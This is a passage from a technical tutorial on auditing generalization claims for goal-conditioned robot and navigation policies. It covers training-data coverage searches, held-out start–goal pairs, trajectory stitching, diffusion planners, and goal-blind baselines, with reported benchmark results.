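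The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split. A baseline without sensors, which can't recognize a place, lost 1.5 points. To find out where the losses came from, Poh and colleagues separated scenes where an original training drive had passed in the same direction from scenes where none had. DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest loss, lost 6.9 points in the first group and 0.7 in the second. If the original training data had simply improved the model's driving in general, the loss should have appeared in both groups.

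They also discuss a contrary result from Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one model, DrivoR, on a benchmark that partly re-renders its scenes. Poh and colleagues did the same with two other models but tested them on the original recorded scenes, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The two results don't directly conflict because the models and scenes differ. Whether the drop also occurs on re-rendered scenes is still an open question.

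*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets that researchers use to train systems that map the road around a car. The datasets' creators had split the data by time, but the cars kept returning to the same streets, so 85.5% of the nuScenes test samples and 41.9% of those in Argoverse 2 lay within 5 metres of a training sample. Holding out whole recordings, a common precaution, does not prevent this overlap.

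In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used benchmarks for robot arms. They judged that in four of them, the training data cover the test or are close to it. The exception was SimplerEnv, which tests in simulation while the standard training data come from real robots. But its rules don't restrict the training data, so Jiang and colleagues trained a 22-million-parameter policy for each task on scripted demonstrations recorded under conditions very close to the official test. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, against 92 for a broadly trained 900-million-parameter model. An audit has to start from the data each policy actually trained on, because an audit of the benchmark's standard data would have missed those demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks either restrict the training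 data or make every submission report how close its data are to the test, though either is harder when outsiders can't search the data.

### Relabelled and augmented goals

The pseudocode already checks every pair that ordinary hindsight relabelling can create, so this relabelling doesn't complicate the search. But other training methods combine states from different trajectories, so a search of the raw recordings can miss pairs the policy was trained on.

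Temporal goal augmentation, which Ghugare and colleagues proposed as a way to teach stitching, works like this:

1. Before training, a clustering algorithm sorts all the recorded states into groups of nearby states. Ghugare and colleagues used 20 groups for the small mazes, 40 for the medium ones and 80 for the large ones.
2. During training, the program picks a state s, the action recorded there and a goal g from later in the same trajectory.
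3. Half of the time, it then picks a random state w from the same group as g. This state will often belong to a different trajectory.
4. It replaces g with a random state that comes after w in w's own trajectory.
5. The network learns to take the recorded action from s when asked for this new goal.

In the four-room building, one recording goes from A to B. The program picks a start in A and a goal in B, finds a state near that goal on a recorded trip from B to D, and replaces the goal with a place in D. The policy then trains on a trip from A to D, although no recording contains one. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) describes the method similarly, as extra sampling of start–goal pairs that the data don't connect.

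Augmentation raised the success rate of RvS, a simple goal-conditioned network, on five of six maze tasks. But if a team withholds all trips from A to D and then trains with augmentation, the policy practises the withheld pair. Success on that pair still shows that the training method can join recordings, but not that the network generalized to a pair absent from its training.

Each swap adds only one join. If the four-room team used this method, one swap could create training pairs for all 40 trials between A and D or between B and C, but the 20 trials between A and C would normally need two. Poorly chosen groups can also create pairs by accident. If a group includes states on both sides of the wall between A and C, a swap can mislabel a trip within A as a trip to C, with actions that lead straight to the wall.

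A start–goal pair may therefore appear in the training set with actions that don't lead to the goal. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that choosing new goals at random from the whole dataset can produce pairs in which the goal can't be reached from the state. So for each trial, the audit should record both whether replaying a recording would solve it and whether its start–goal pair occurred in training. The second check requires a log of the goals used in training, or at least the code and random seeds to regenerate them.

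### The audit of the four rooms

The four-room team used only hindsight relabelling, so it can search the recordings directly. Suppose a trial succeeds if the policy stops within a metre of the goal, and replay works reliably for gaps of up to 50 cm. The team measures distance around walls and searches with a 50 cm tolerance. It also tries 10 cm, which looks stricter.

| Tolerance | Success on covered trials | Success on uncovered trials |
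|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 96 of 100 (96%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| 10 cm | 68 of 70 (97%) | 52 of 90 (58%) |

With a 50 cm threshold, the search results match the earlier sorting by room. The team's first reported success rate of 75% combines near-perfect results on familiar trips with a 40% success rate on trips whose start and goal are not connected by any recording.

With a 10 cm tolerance, 30 familiar trials move into the uncovered group. Each has a matching recording between 10 and 50 cm away, which is close enough for replay to work, and the policy succeeded in 28 of the 30 trials. Including them raises the apparent success rate on new trips from 40% to 58%, even though the policy hasn't changed. A tolerance that is too loose causes the opposite error. At 3 metres, a recording that stays in A and B could count as covering a trip from A to a spot just inside D, and the uncovered group would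 lose trials that do require a join.

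## Holding out start–goal pairs

The four-room team had 60 uncovered trials only because its recordings happened to stay within two neighbouring rooms. Most testers have to create uncovered trials deliberately, by choosing some start–goal pairs and making sure that no training trajectory connects them. They can collect new data under rules that prevent a connection, or delete the connecting trajectories from an existing dataset and retrain the policy.

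### Two ways to make the gap

Testers have the most control when they collect new data. They can confine each data collector to its own part of the map, or stop every trip after a short distance. Under either rule, no trajectory ever connects some start–goal pairs, however long collection continues. All the experiments described below that withheld a connection used newly collected data, which is easy to produce in a simulator.

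With recordings from a real robot, deletion may be the only practical option. The tester reruns the coverage audit to list every trajectory that connects a chosen pair, then removes them all. Deleting a little beyond the tolerance makes sense, because a recording that passes 55 cm from the goal still helps a lot when the tolerance is 50 cm.

Deleting whole trajectories can remove too much. Suppose the four-room team wanted to withhold all trips between A and B. It would have to delete 400 recordings, the only ones that enter room A. The new policy would then fail in A because the room was unfamiliar, so the test would measure generalization to a new room rather than to a new start–goal pair.

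Cutting trajectories does less damage. Suppose the team had another 50 recordings that run from A through B to D. It could cut each one in B and store the halves separately, so that hindsight relabelling no longer pairs a start in A with a goal in D. But the first half would end exactly where the second begins, at the same speed and heading, which makes the halves easier to join than two independent trips. Discarding a metre or two around each cut avoids this.

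The tester then has to train the policy from scratch, because a policy that continues its earlier training may retain what it learned from the deleted trajectories. Having less data could also lower the score by itself, so the tester can train a second policy with the same amount of unrelated data deleted instead. If both policies do equally well on familiar pairs but only the second reaches the withheld goals, it succeeded because its training data included the connecting trajectories.

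### Checking that the test is fair

A split can make a trial impossible by accident, so the tester should check it before running the policy.

Both the start and the goal of a held-out pair must have appeared in those roles during training. Hindsight relabelling takes goals from the later steps of a trajectory, so a place that occurs only at the first step of trajectories has never served as a goal. The tester should count the trajectories that leave the area around the start and those that arrive near the goal, then compare these counts with those for ordinary training pairs.

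A path also has to exist through the remaining recordings. A graph search can find one and count its joins:

1. Make every recorded state a node.
2. Link each state to the next one in its trajectory, at a cost of 0.
3. Link each state to any state of another trajectory within the tolerance, at a cost of 1.
4. Find the cheapest path from a state near the start to a state near the goal.

If the search finds a path with no joins, a single trajectory still connects the pair, so the pair doesn't belong in the test. If joins are needed, the search finds the smallest number that solves the trial, which is one for A to D and two for A to C. If the search finds no path, the recordings don't contain all the parts of a solution.

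A robot may be unable to follow a path from this graph, for instance when two nearby states are on opposite sides of a wall or have opposite velocities. The last check is therefore to run a planner that uses only the training transitions, with a simple controller steering the robot along the planned path. If the robot reliably reaches the goal this way, missing data can't explain the policy's failure.

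The number of joins also helps predict the success rate. The four-room policy succeeded in 96% of covered trials. If switching between recordings caused no extra failures, and failures on separate legs were independent, it would complete about 0.96² = 92% of trips with one join and 0.96³ = 88% of trips with two. Suppose its 24 successes on uncovered trials were 22 of the 40 trials with one join and 2 of the 20 with two. Those rates are 55% and 10%, far below the predicted 92% and 88%, so the policy has trouble switching between recordings.

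### Mazes divided into regions

Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the three D4RL maze layouts, with both the ball and the four-legged robot. Each data collector travelled between random starts and goals within its own region of the maze. Neighbouring regions overlap slightly, so a route exists from one region to another. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* reports that the overlap is one block of the maze.

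The direction of travel is also randomized in the new data. In D4RL's data for the smallest maze, the agent always moves right along the top row, so a policy could pick the correct action there from the agent's position alone. In the new data, the agent moves left or right depending on its goal.

For each maze, they ran every method with five random seeds on two to six random pairs whose start and goal were in different regions. Choosing pairs this way excludes near-duplicates unless an endpoint lies where regions overlap, because a single collector may then have visited both the start and the goal. They don't report searching the finished recordings to rule this out.

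RvS and the Decision Transformer both struggled. Ghugare and colleagues show their main results as charts, but *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* lists success rates for the ball mazes, in percent:

| Maze | RvS | RvS with augmentation (two versions) | Decision Diffuser | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 17 | 97 and 76 | 0 | 100 |
| Medium | 1 | 55 and 21 | 30 | 100 |
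| Large | 3 | 38 and 31 | 0 | 100 |

The last two columns show results for planners, which this section describes later. CompDiffuser serves as the planner check. It trained on the same recordings as RvS and solved every pair, so a lack of solutions in the data doesn't explain RvS's failures.

Temporal goal augmentation, which improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks, also helped when the input was images. Ghugare and colleagues tested it on four image-based tasks, and it improved RvS on all of them and the Decision Transformer on three. One of these tasks held out a total reward instead of a location. It had two keys, each worth one point. Each of the two data collectors only ever fetched one key, but the target at test time was two points.

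Ghugare and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on 10 million transitions from the ball mazes, ten times the original amount, and its results barely improved. Adding layers had no effect. Their theory predicts that more data from the same collectors won't help.

### When the usual behaviour leads to the join

A withheld pair can be easy if the usual behaviour at the start happens to lead towards the join. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two datasets that show this for policies that receive a desired total reward instead of a goal. A simulated point moves in a plane where a wall limits its routes, and the point earns reward only inside a goal region.

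In the stitch-easy dataset, some recordings begin in the start area and head upwards, while others begin at the left side and head for the goal. A point that follows the first group will reach places from which the second group leads to the goal. Stitch-hard adds recordings that leave the start area to the right, away from where the two groups meet. Both datasets are designed to contain no trip from the start area to the goal, which excludes near-duplicates of that route.

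RvS did almost as well as dynamic-programming methods on stitch-easy but failed on stitch-hard. Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that it had only been following the usual behaviour and that the requested reward had not steered it towards the join. TD3+BC, one of the dynamic-programming methods, also struggled on stitch-hard, so the failure isn't limited to outcome-conditioned policies.

The Decision Transformer failed even on stitch-easy. It receives the trip's recent history as well as the current state. Every recorded trip that began in the start area continued to the top, and the model did too. A policy with memory can therefore fail to stitch because it can use the history to match the current trip to a recorded one. Even if RvS can stitch, a model that receives a longer history may not.

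### The OGBench stitch datasets

The "stitch" datasets of *OGBench* create the gap by limiting each recorded trip to four cells. A test trip can require joining up to eight of these. Recorded trips can start and end anywhere in the maze, so they overlap throughout it, whereas Ghugare and colleagues' regions meet only in narrow strips. A policy trained on the *OGBench* data therefore has many more places to join recordings, but it may also have to join many more of them.

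The same mazes also come with "navigate" data, in which the agent repeatedly travels to random goals without the four-cell limit. Running a method on both datasets gives a comparison similar to the one after deletion, since the maze and test pairs stay the same.

Under the limit, no single trajectory can connect a start and goal more than four cells apart along the corridors. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, confirm that individual segments don't span the start–goal pairs. A benchmark user could check this for each pair with the graph search, which would also show how many joins the pair needs.

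The success rates below, in percent, come from *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*. Behavioural cloning here means imitation with a goal as input, much like RvS. Contrastive RL trains a network to distinguish states that came later in a trajectory from states that didn't. HIQL learns a value function, uses it to choose intermediate goals and then acts to reach them.

| Agent and maze | Behavioural cloning | Contrastive RL | HIQL | CompDiffuser |
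|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 45 | 53 | 94 | 96 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 3 | 11 | 67 | 86 |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 0 | 0 | 21 | 65 |
| Humanoid, medium | 29 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 6 | 31 | 72 |
| Humanoid, giant | 0 | 0 | 12 | 67 |

Imitation reaches some goals in the medium mazes, so such policies can sometimes solve a withheld pair, but it almost never succeeds in the large mazes. Walking farther is harder even without joins, and only the results on "navigate" data could show how much of the decline comes from the added distance.

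Each of these scores averages just five start–goal pairs, with small random changes to the endpoints. HIQL's 21% for the four-legged robot in the giant maze could come from always solving one pair and almost never the other four, or from solving each of the five some of the time. Those are very different abilities, so testers should publish the result for each pair.

*OGBench* applies a looser check than the planner test. For each type of task, it aimed to include at least one task on which the best existing method succeeded 20–30% of the time, as evidence that the dataset contained a solution. A zero success rate on a harder task could still have meant that the data were insufficient. CompDiffuser's later results make this much less likely for the giant mazes.

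The benchmark also withholds combinations of skills. In AntSoccer, some recordings show the four-legged robot walking through a maze without a ball, and others show it dribbling a ball that is already nearby. In the test, the robot must walk to a distant ball and then dribble it to a target. Searching the recordings by the robot's positions alone could produce false matches, because a walk without the ball might follow the path the test requires.

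### Planners that assemble a trip from segments

The strongest claims of solving new start–goal combinations come from work on diffusion planners. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced one called Diffuser in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. It treats a trajectory as a table with one column per time step and trains a network to remove noise from such tables. To plan a path, it fills a table with random noise, fixes the first column at the start and the last at the goal, and removes the noise in many small steps. At each denoising step, the network adjusts each column using only the columns near it, and repeating this makes the whole path consistent.

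In one demonstration, Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories. It then produced V-shaped plans, which follow one line to a crossing and turn onto another. No training trajectory had that shape, so Diffuser can't have copied a complete route. But Janner and colleagues present the plans as an illustration and give no success rate.

Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on D4RL's ball mazes, where it averaged 119.5 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. When they drew a new goal for each episode, it averaged 129.4, against 16.9 for the best learned alternative. These tests don't exclude near-duplicates of training trips. The training data consist of trips between random places in the same mazes, and the paper describes no withheld start–goal pairs. The scores are good evidence that Diffuser can follow a long route to a requested goal, but not evidence that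 the route was new.

Decision Diffuser, a related planner that also generates a trip as a whole, scored 0%, 30% and 0% on the region-split mazes. So generating a path at test time doesn't guarantee that a planner can join recordings.

CompDiffuser, from *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), was designed to join pieces of trajectories. It trains on short, overlapping pieces. At test time, it starts several pieces as noise, fixes the first to the start and the last to the goal, and removes the noise from all of them together. Each piece takes the overlapping parts of its neighbours as input, so the pieces gradually line up into one path. It scored 65–68% in *OGBench*'s giant mazes and had perfect scores on the region-split mazes, in both cases after training on data without connecting trips.

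Several choices by its designers contributed to those scores:

- CompDiffuser doesn't work out how many pieces to use. In the giant ball maze, it performed about equally well with 7 to 12 pieces, but a good number depends on the task and gives the planner a hint about the length of the route.
- It planned in map coordinates and left the leg movements to a second network. When it planned the robot's joint positions and velocities too, success in the giant maze fell from 65% to 28%.
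- It could make a new plan when the robot strayed from the old one. Without this, success in the same maze was 27%.

Lee and colleagues sampled 20 CompDiffuser plans for each of the five start–goal pairs in the four-legged robot's giant maze. Between 15% and 60% of the plans didn't pass through walls, depending on the pair. The robot still reached its goal more often than that, probably because it replanned.

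Lee and colleagues attribute the invalid plans to averaging. At a fork, one piece may follow the left corridor while its neighbour follows the right, and the average of the two runs through the wall between them. Plans with more pieces have more chances for such a mismatch. Their method adds noise to a draft plan, removes it and measures how much the plan has changed. A plan that resembles the training data comes back almost unchanged, while one that cuts through a wall changes a lot. The method uses this change, along with any disagreement between neighbouring pieces, to steer the plan. They report higher success rates than earlier planners of this kind on the *OGBench* tasks, with the largest gains on long trips.

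### Moving boxes to new places

Bortkiewicz and colleagues used the Quarters and Few-to-Many box tasks to test agents that learn by trial and error rather than by imitating recorded actions. Each agent collected 500 million transitions during training. A network called a critic estimates the future reward, Q, of taking an action given a particular goal, and the agent favours actions with high estimates.

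The experiments compare two ways to train the critic:

$$\text{Monte Carlo:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t,g) \leftarrow G_t$$

$$\text{Temporal difference:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t,g) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},g)$$

G_t is the discounted reward that followed in the same episode, r_t is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. Only the second rule passes information directly between trajectories. Suppose one trajectory reaches a waypoint after two steps, another goes from that waypoint to the goal in three, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the waypoint has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Temporal-difference learning uses that value to give the start of the first trajectory a value of 0.9² × 0.81 ≈ 0.66. The first trajectory's Monte Carlo return is zero because it never reached the goal.

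In Quarters, on a six-by-six grid, the results follow this logic when there is only one box. The temporal-difference method DQN succeeded almost every time on both the training moves and the diagonal test, while two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive RL and C-learning, did much worse on the test than in training. DQN's advantage shrank as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes its test success was 0%. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues inspected runs with more boxes, they saw more failures in which the agent had moved a box too early and reached an arrangement absent from training.

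The Monte Carlo methods did better in Few-to-Many, which is a closed test. After training on tasks that required moving three of four boxes, contrastive RL still did well when it had to move all four. In a version with three boxes, one of them already in place during training, every method except a Monte Carlo version of DQN showed a fairly small drop on the test. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that poor exploration limited the DQN version's performance.

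These splits may not exclude near-duplicates. They withhold tasks, but an agent that collects its own data can do things its task doesn't require. Bortkiewicz and colleagues kept the agents' behaviour about as random as a uniform choice among three of the six actions. An agent could therefore carry a box into the diagonal quarter by chance during training, and hindsight relabelling would make that a training example of a withheld task.

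Such accidents are much more likely to cover the test pairs when there are few boxes. Each quarter has nine squares, so one box gives 4 × 9 × 9 = 324 diagonal start–goal pairs. Four boxes can be arranged in 126 ways within a quarter, which gives 4 × 126 × 126 = 63,504 pairs. DQN's fall from near-perfect success to zero may therefore partly reflect falling coverage. Its training also paired half of the relabelled states with random goals. If those goals came from other episodes, DQN trained directly on many of the withheld pairs, though no recording connected the start to the goal. A program could count how often each test pair occurred in an episode and how often it was used for training.

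### The dispute over scale

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also found that larger critics narrowed the gap between training and test success for both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods. They concluded that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between the two methods. This seems to contradict Ghugare and colleagues, who found no benefit from additional layers.

Ghugare and colleagues added layers to a small transformer that imitates actions in a fixed dataset, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged a critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight of 1,024. The larger critic has more than a hundred times as many weights between hidden layers. Its architecture was changed at the same time, so its size may not account for the whole improvement.

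A critic may also benefit more from size than an imitator does. Giving similar internal representations to states that lead to similar places helps a critic estimate an action's value for many goals, and it can also connect two trajectories. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think something like this explains the Monte Carlo successes, but they didn't test it directly. The *OGBench* results offer limited support. On fixed data, contrastive RL beat behavioural cloning in both medium mazes, but both methods scored zero in the giant mazes.

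The tests differ as well. Few-to-Many is closed, and the agents had 500 million transitions to encounter its arrangements. In the region-split mazes, the collectors never cross between sides, and trips from the two sides can be joined only in a narrow overlap. Ten times more data from those collectors adds no new kind of trip, but an online agent can add one by exploring further.

So both results can be correct, and neither supports a general rule about scale. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tried the larger critics only in Few-to-Many, so their results don't show whether size helps when the agent is likely to reach unfamiliar arrangements. Running the same critics on Quarters would test that, if someone also counts the accidental diagonal moves. To find out whether imitation explains the difference, a tester could train small and large versions of both a policy and a critic on the same region-split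 recordings.

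## Ruling out success that does not depend on the goal

Withholding a start–goal pair means that no recording contains the whole trip, but a policy may still be able to make the trip without using the start and the goal together. In the stitch-easy data, for instance, following the usual behaviour at the start was enough to reach the join. Anyone who claims that a policy combines recordings to reach its goals should therefore check that its success depended on the goal it received.

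### How a policy can pass anyway

Sometimes the current state is enough to predict the right action. Every recorded trip out of room A uses the door to B, so a policy can learn to take that door whatever the goal. For a trip to D, this happens to be a good first move.

A policy can also succeed using the goal alone. Ghugare and colleagues describe a small world in which every recorded action towards state 4 is a move to the right. A policy that ignores its current state and moves right whenever the goal is 4 fits these recordings perfectly. It fails from state 2, where moving right is wrong, but it would pass any test where moving right happened to be correct.

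A policy may also reach the goal by wandering, which is more likely when the success radius is large. Suppose each room measures 4 by 4 metres. A circle with a radius of 1 metre covers about 3.1 of the room's 16 square metres, so a robot that stops at a random point in the correct room succeeds up to 20% of the time. If passing within a metre of the goal counted as success, one straight walk across the middle of the room would succeed for half of the possible goal positions in it.

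*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends that the agent signal when it has finished and that the tester judge its position at that moment. By default, the agent succeeds if it is within twice its body width of the goal, measured along a walkable path. Many tests allow a greater distance. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical threshold for agents that follow written directions.

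### Two small decision problems

Ghugare and colleagues built two problems to find out why outcome-conditioned policies occasionally solve a withheld pair. In each problem, two collectors move up or right through a few numbered states and record their trips. A Decision Transformer then has to make a trip that neither collector made.

The smaller problem has five states, and each trip takes two steps. The test trip goes from state 1 to state 4 and has to begin with a move up. Two simple rules fit the recordings:

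- In state 1, go up, whatever the goal.
- If the goal is 4, go right, whatever the state.

The two rules overlap only when the agent is in state 1 and the goal is 4. That pair was withheld from the training data, so nothing in the data determines which rule to follow. Of ten models trained with different random seeds, three followed the state rule and succeeded, while seven followed the goal rule and failed. Ghugare and colleagues then changed the recordings so that the correct action in state 1 depended on the goal. The state rule no longer fitted the data, and all ten runs failed.

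The larger problem has seven states and three-step trips, and the test trip goes from state 0 to state 4. The only shortcut here was that the state alone determined the first action. All ten runs succeeded, but none did after the same change to the recordings.

The larger problem provides much stronger evidence. If the change had made no difference, all three successes in the smaller problem would still have fallen among the ten original runs about 11% of the time. The chance of all ten successes in the larger problem falling among the original runs would be about 1 in 185,000.

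To confirm the explanation, Ghugare and colleagues changed one input and checked whether the model's output stayed the same. In the larger problem, when they kept the model in state 0 and gave it different goals, its action didn't change. For models that ignored the state, they did the same check by changing the state instead of the goal.

These models may still have used the goal for part of the trip. A model can leave the start without using the goal, then use it after reaching a state from which the recordings lead to the goal. Ghugare and colleagues suspect that similar shortcuts explain the occasional successes in their maze experiments, but they tested this only in the small problems.

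### Why training can weaken the use of the goal

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, offer a reason why a policy might learn to neglect its goal. They measure how much the goal reveals about the recorded action once the state is known. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, I(A; G | S). Under hindsight relabelling, they prove that it can't increase as the goal moves further into the future:

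$$I(A_t; S_{t+k} \mid S_t) \;\ge\; I(A_t; S_{t+k'} \mid S_t) \quad \text{for } k' > k$$

For example, a robot can put three objects in place in six different orders, all ending in the same arrangement. If the orders are equally common, there are log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which object the robot moves first. Using the state just after the first move as the goal removes all of this uncertainty, while using the final arrangement removes none.

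The proof assumes that each recorded action depended only on the current state, which isn't true of collectors who keep one purpose throughout a trip. Two collectors might leave a room by different doors, cross the same hall and finish in different rooms. A collector's position in the hall doesn't indicate which door they used, but their final room does.

To separate the effect from the difficulty of long trips, Zhou, Dong and Kao also used a perfect planner to give each policy a series of nearby subgoals. Imitation policies trained on more distant goals still did much worse, and small changes to the goal had less effect on their actions. Training on distant goals can therefore make a policy respond weakly to nearby ones.

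### Swapping the goal

The most direct control is to change the goal and see whether the policy changes its actions where it should.

1. Choose a state from which a planner would set off in different directions for two goals. In room B, for example, A and D require different doors.
2. Start the policy from exactly the same state with each goal. A Decision Transformer receives the goal again at every step, so the tester has to replace every copy.
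3. Compare each first action with the planner's choice, accepting any equally good alternative.
4. Let both trials finish and record which goal, if either, the policy reached.

Swapping the goal should sometimes have no effect on a policy's behaviour. For example, trips from A to B and from A to D both begin at the same door. Zhou, Dong and Kao point out that moving the spot where a robot has to put a cube shouldn't affect its behaviour before it picks the cube up. The tester should therefore use a planner to choose the states in which to swap goals, and include the starts of the withheld trips. Otherwise, a policy that uses the goal only at familiar junctions could pass.

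Swapping the goal can't detect a policy that ignores its state. The rule "go right for goal 4" changes the action whenever the goal changes to or from 4, so the tester should also keep the goal fixed and vary the start. An unfamiliar goal may also change the network's output arbitrarily, so the new action must be correct, not just different. Some robot models fail more plainly and keep pursuing the old target when the instruction changes.

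### Running the trials without one of the inputs

A goal-blind baseline shows how many trials can be solved without the goal. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, built such baselines by replacing an input with zeros and retraining the same network. Retraining matters because a policy trained with goals may behave erratically when it receives zeros instead.

The agents in this test follow written directions through houses they did not see in training. The table gives their success rates in percent under two training procedures. In one, the agent always takes the correct step during training, even if it predicted a different one. In the other, it takes the steps it chooses and learns to get back on course.

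| Inputs | Correct steps in training | Agent's own steps in training |
|---|---|---|
| Images, directions and previous action | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| No directions | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| No images | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Previous action only | 17.1 | 3.2 |

Under the first procedure, the agent without directions did almost as well as the full model, and the agent without images outperformed it. The full model was clearly ahead only under the second. A tester should therefore train the baselines exactly as they train the policy. These controls don't always expose a problem. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020), which tests agents on long routes through continuous space, reports 20% success for the full model in unfamiliar buildings and lower scores for every version with an input removed.

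A state-blind baseline receives the goal but not the current state. If it succeeds, a fixed response to the goal was enough. A random-walk baseline estimates how often an agent reaches the goal by chance within the time limit, but it can be too easy to beat. A legged robot taking random actions may fall over immediately, whereas a goal-blind policy can walk well, and some navigation agents explore effectively without planning.

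The score of a baseline that isn't given the goal also depends on which recordings it imitates. In D4RL's smallest maze for a four-legged robot, Emmons and colleagues scored 54.6 by imitating all the recordings without a goal and 65.4 with one. In the medium maze with "play" data, the scores were 0.0 and 58.1, but imitating only the successful recordings, still without a goal, scored 42.1. Because the test has a single fixed goal, a policy trained only on successful recordings can learn where to go without being given the goal. Testing several goals prevents this and can also change the conclusions. On the same large maze layout, *OGBench* found that the ranking of two methods reversed.

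Two policies can have similar total scores and still behave differently. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to walk to a target and then answer questions about the route. It reached none of its 200 targets but answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, while the same model without images scored 45.4%. The agent did better than the model without images on questions about whether an object was present or had disappeared from view (61.8% against 36.3%), but worse on questions about whether an object existed (40.7% against 57.5%).

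A tester should therefore compare the policy with its baselines on each trial. If a baseline that is not given the goal succeeds, this shows only that the trial didn't require the goal, but the policy under test may still have used it.

### Comparing the path with the shortest one

A policy that finds its goal by wandering will usually take a long path. Anderson and colleagues recommend a score called SPL, which weights each success by the efficiency of the path:

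$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

N is the number of trials, and S_i is 1 if trial i succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The efficiency e_i compares ℓ_i, the length of the shortest path, with p_i, the length of the path the agent took. An agent scores 0.5 if it takes the shortest path but succeeds in only half its trials, or if it always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary, so it helps to report success and path length separately as well. *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) used a cut-off instead, counting a trial only if the agent reached the goal within 1.5 times the shortest distance.

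The shortest path used for scoring should be one that can be assembled from the recordings. In the building, the route from the centre of A to the centre of C is 4 metres through the unused door and 12 metres through B and D. A policy that joined its recordings perfectly would take the 12-metre route and score only 0.33 against the direct one.

Path length has other weaknesses as a control. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) notes that the score is more forgiving on long routes: a 2-metre detour lowers it to 0.67 on a 4-metre route but only to 0.94 on a 30-metre one. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score at all. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that a competent agent can also lose points for taking a longer path that is faster. A long path doesn't prove that the policy wandered, because hindsight relabelling gives it no incentive to take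 short paths. The most serious weakness is that a goal-blind policy can score perfectly if its habitual path leads straight to the goal.

### Leaving each junction in several directions

The remaining control is to change the data so that an agent can no longer solve the task by habit, ignoring the goal. Recorded trips should leave each junction in several directions, with the goal determining which one. Ghugare and colleagues did this in their small problems and region-split mazes.

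The test map also needs to give the agent more than one way to go. *Are You Looking?* (2019) gives the example of an agent told to turn left at the couch. If the route allows only one left turn, the agent can follow the instruction without seeing the couch.

Before collecting new data, a tester can train one simple classifier to predict the recorded direction from the state alone and another to predict it from the goal alone. If either is almost always right at the decisions a withheld trip requires, a policy could pass the test without using both the state and the goal. Even when the recorded exits from a junction vary, subtler clues to the direction may remain, such as the robot's heading as it approaches. If a policy fails after the exits are varied, its earlier success probably came from repeating the usual direction, but a different training method might still produce a policy that learns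 to make the choice.

### The four rooms without a goal

The four-room team retrains its policy on the same 1,000 recordings with zeros in place of the goal. The retrained policy solves 18 of the 60 uncovered trials (30%), compared with 24 (40%) for the original.

An agent can reach some goals without using the goal it is given, because it learns habitual trips from the recordings. From A, it leaves by the only recorded exit and often continues from B into D. Most recorded trips also stop at a few places, such as a desk, and several test goals are within a metre of these places.

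Suppose the trial-by-trial comparison shows that the original policy also solved all 18. Then three-quarters of its successes on uncovered trials did not need the goal, and only the other six, 10% of the 60 trials, suggest that the goal helped. If the goal made no difference, the chance that all six disagreements would favour the original policy is 1 in 64.

The team could make the exit from A depend on the goal by opening a storeroom off A and recording 400 trips between it and A. Recorded trips out of A would then use two doors about equally often, and there would still be no recording that connects A and D. After retraining on these data, a goal-blind policy should head for the storeroom on about half its trips out of A, while a policy that uses its goal should still take the door to B when asked for D.

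## Holding out start states, goal locations, maps and dynamics

The storeroom changed what the four-room team recorded, but the test trips still begin and end in familiar places, and the building works as it did during training. To claim broader generalization, the team needs trials with an unfamiliar start, goal, map or set of dynamics, changing one at a time. Most of the tests described here date from 2018 to 2024 and used small networks trained for one game or task, so their designs are still useful but their scores are poor evidence about newer systems.

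### Three kinds of start state

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how an agent could get to them:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent regularly visits when it acts on its own from its usual start.
- Off-policy states are those the agent doesn't visit, although a different policy could reach them from the same start.
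- Unreachable states are those that no policy can reach from that start, although the rules of the environment still say what would happen there.

In their example, an agent on a grid moves one column to the right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never get to the upper left corner from its usual start, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal.

Witty and colleagues count only success in unreachable states as clear evidence of generalization. An agent that stores one table entry per state could do perfectly in the other two classes if it had explored enough, and few people would say it generalizes.

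For a policy trained offline, whether a start state is reachable doesn't determine whether the training data covers it. The recordings may omit a state the policy can reach, or start in one it could never reach from its own start. The tester should therefore search the recordings for each new start state, reachable or not.

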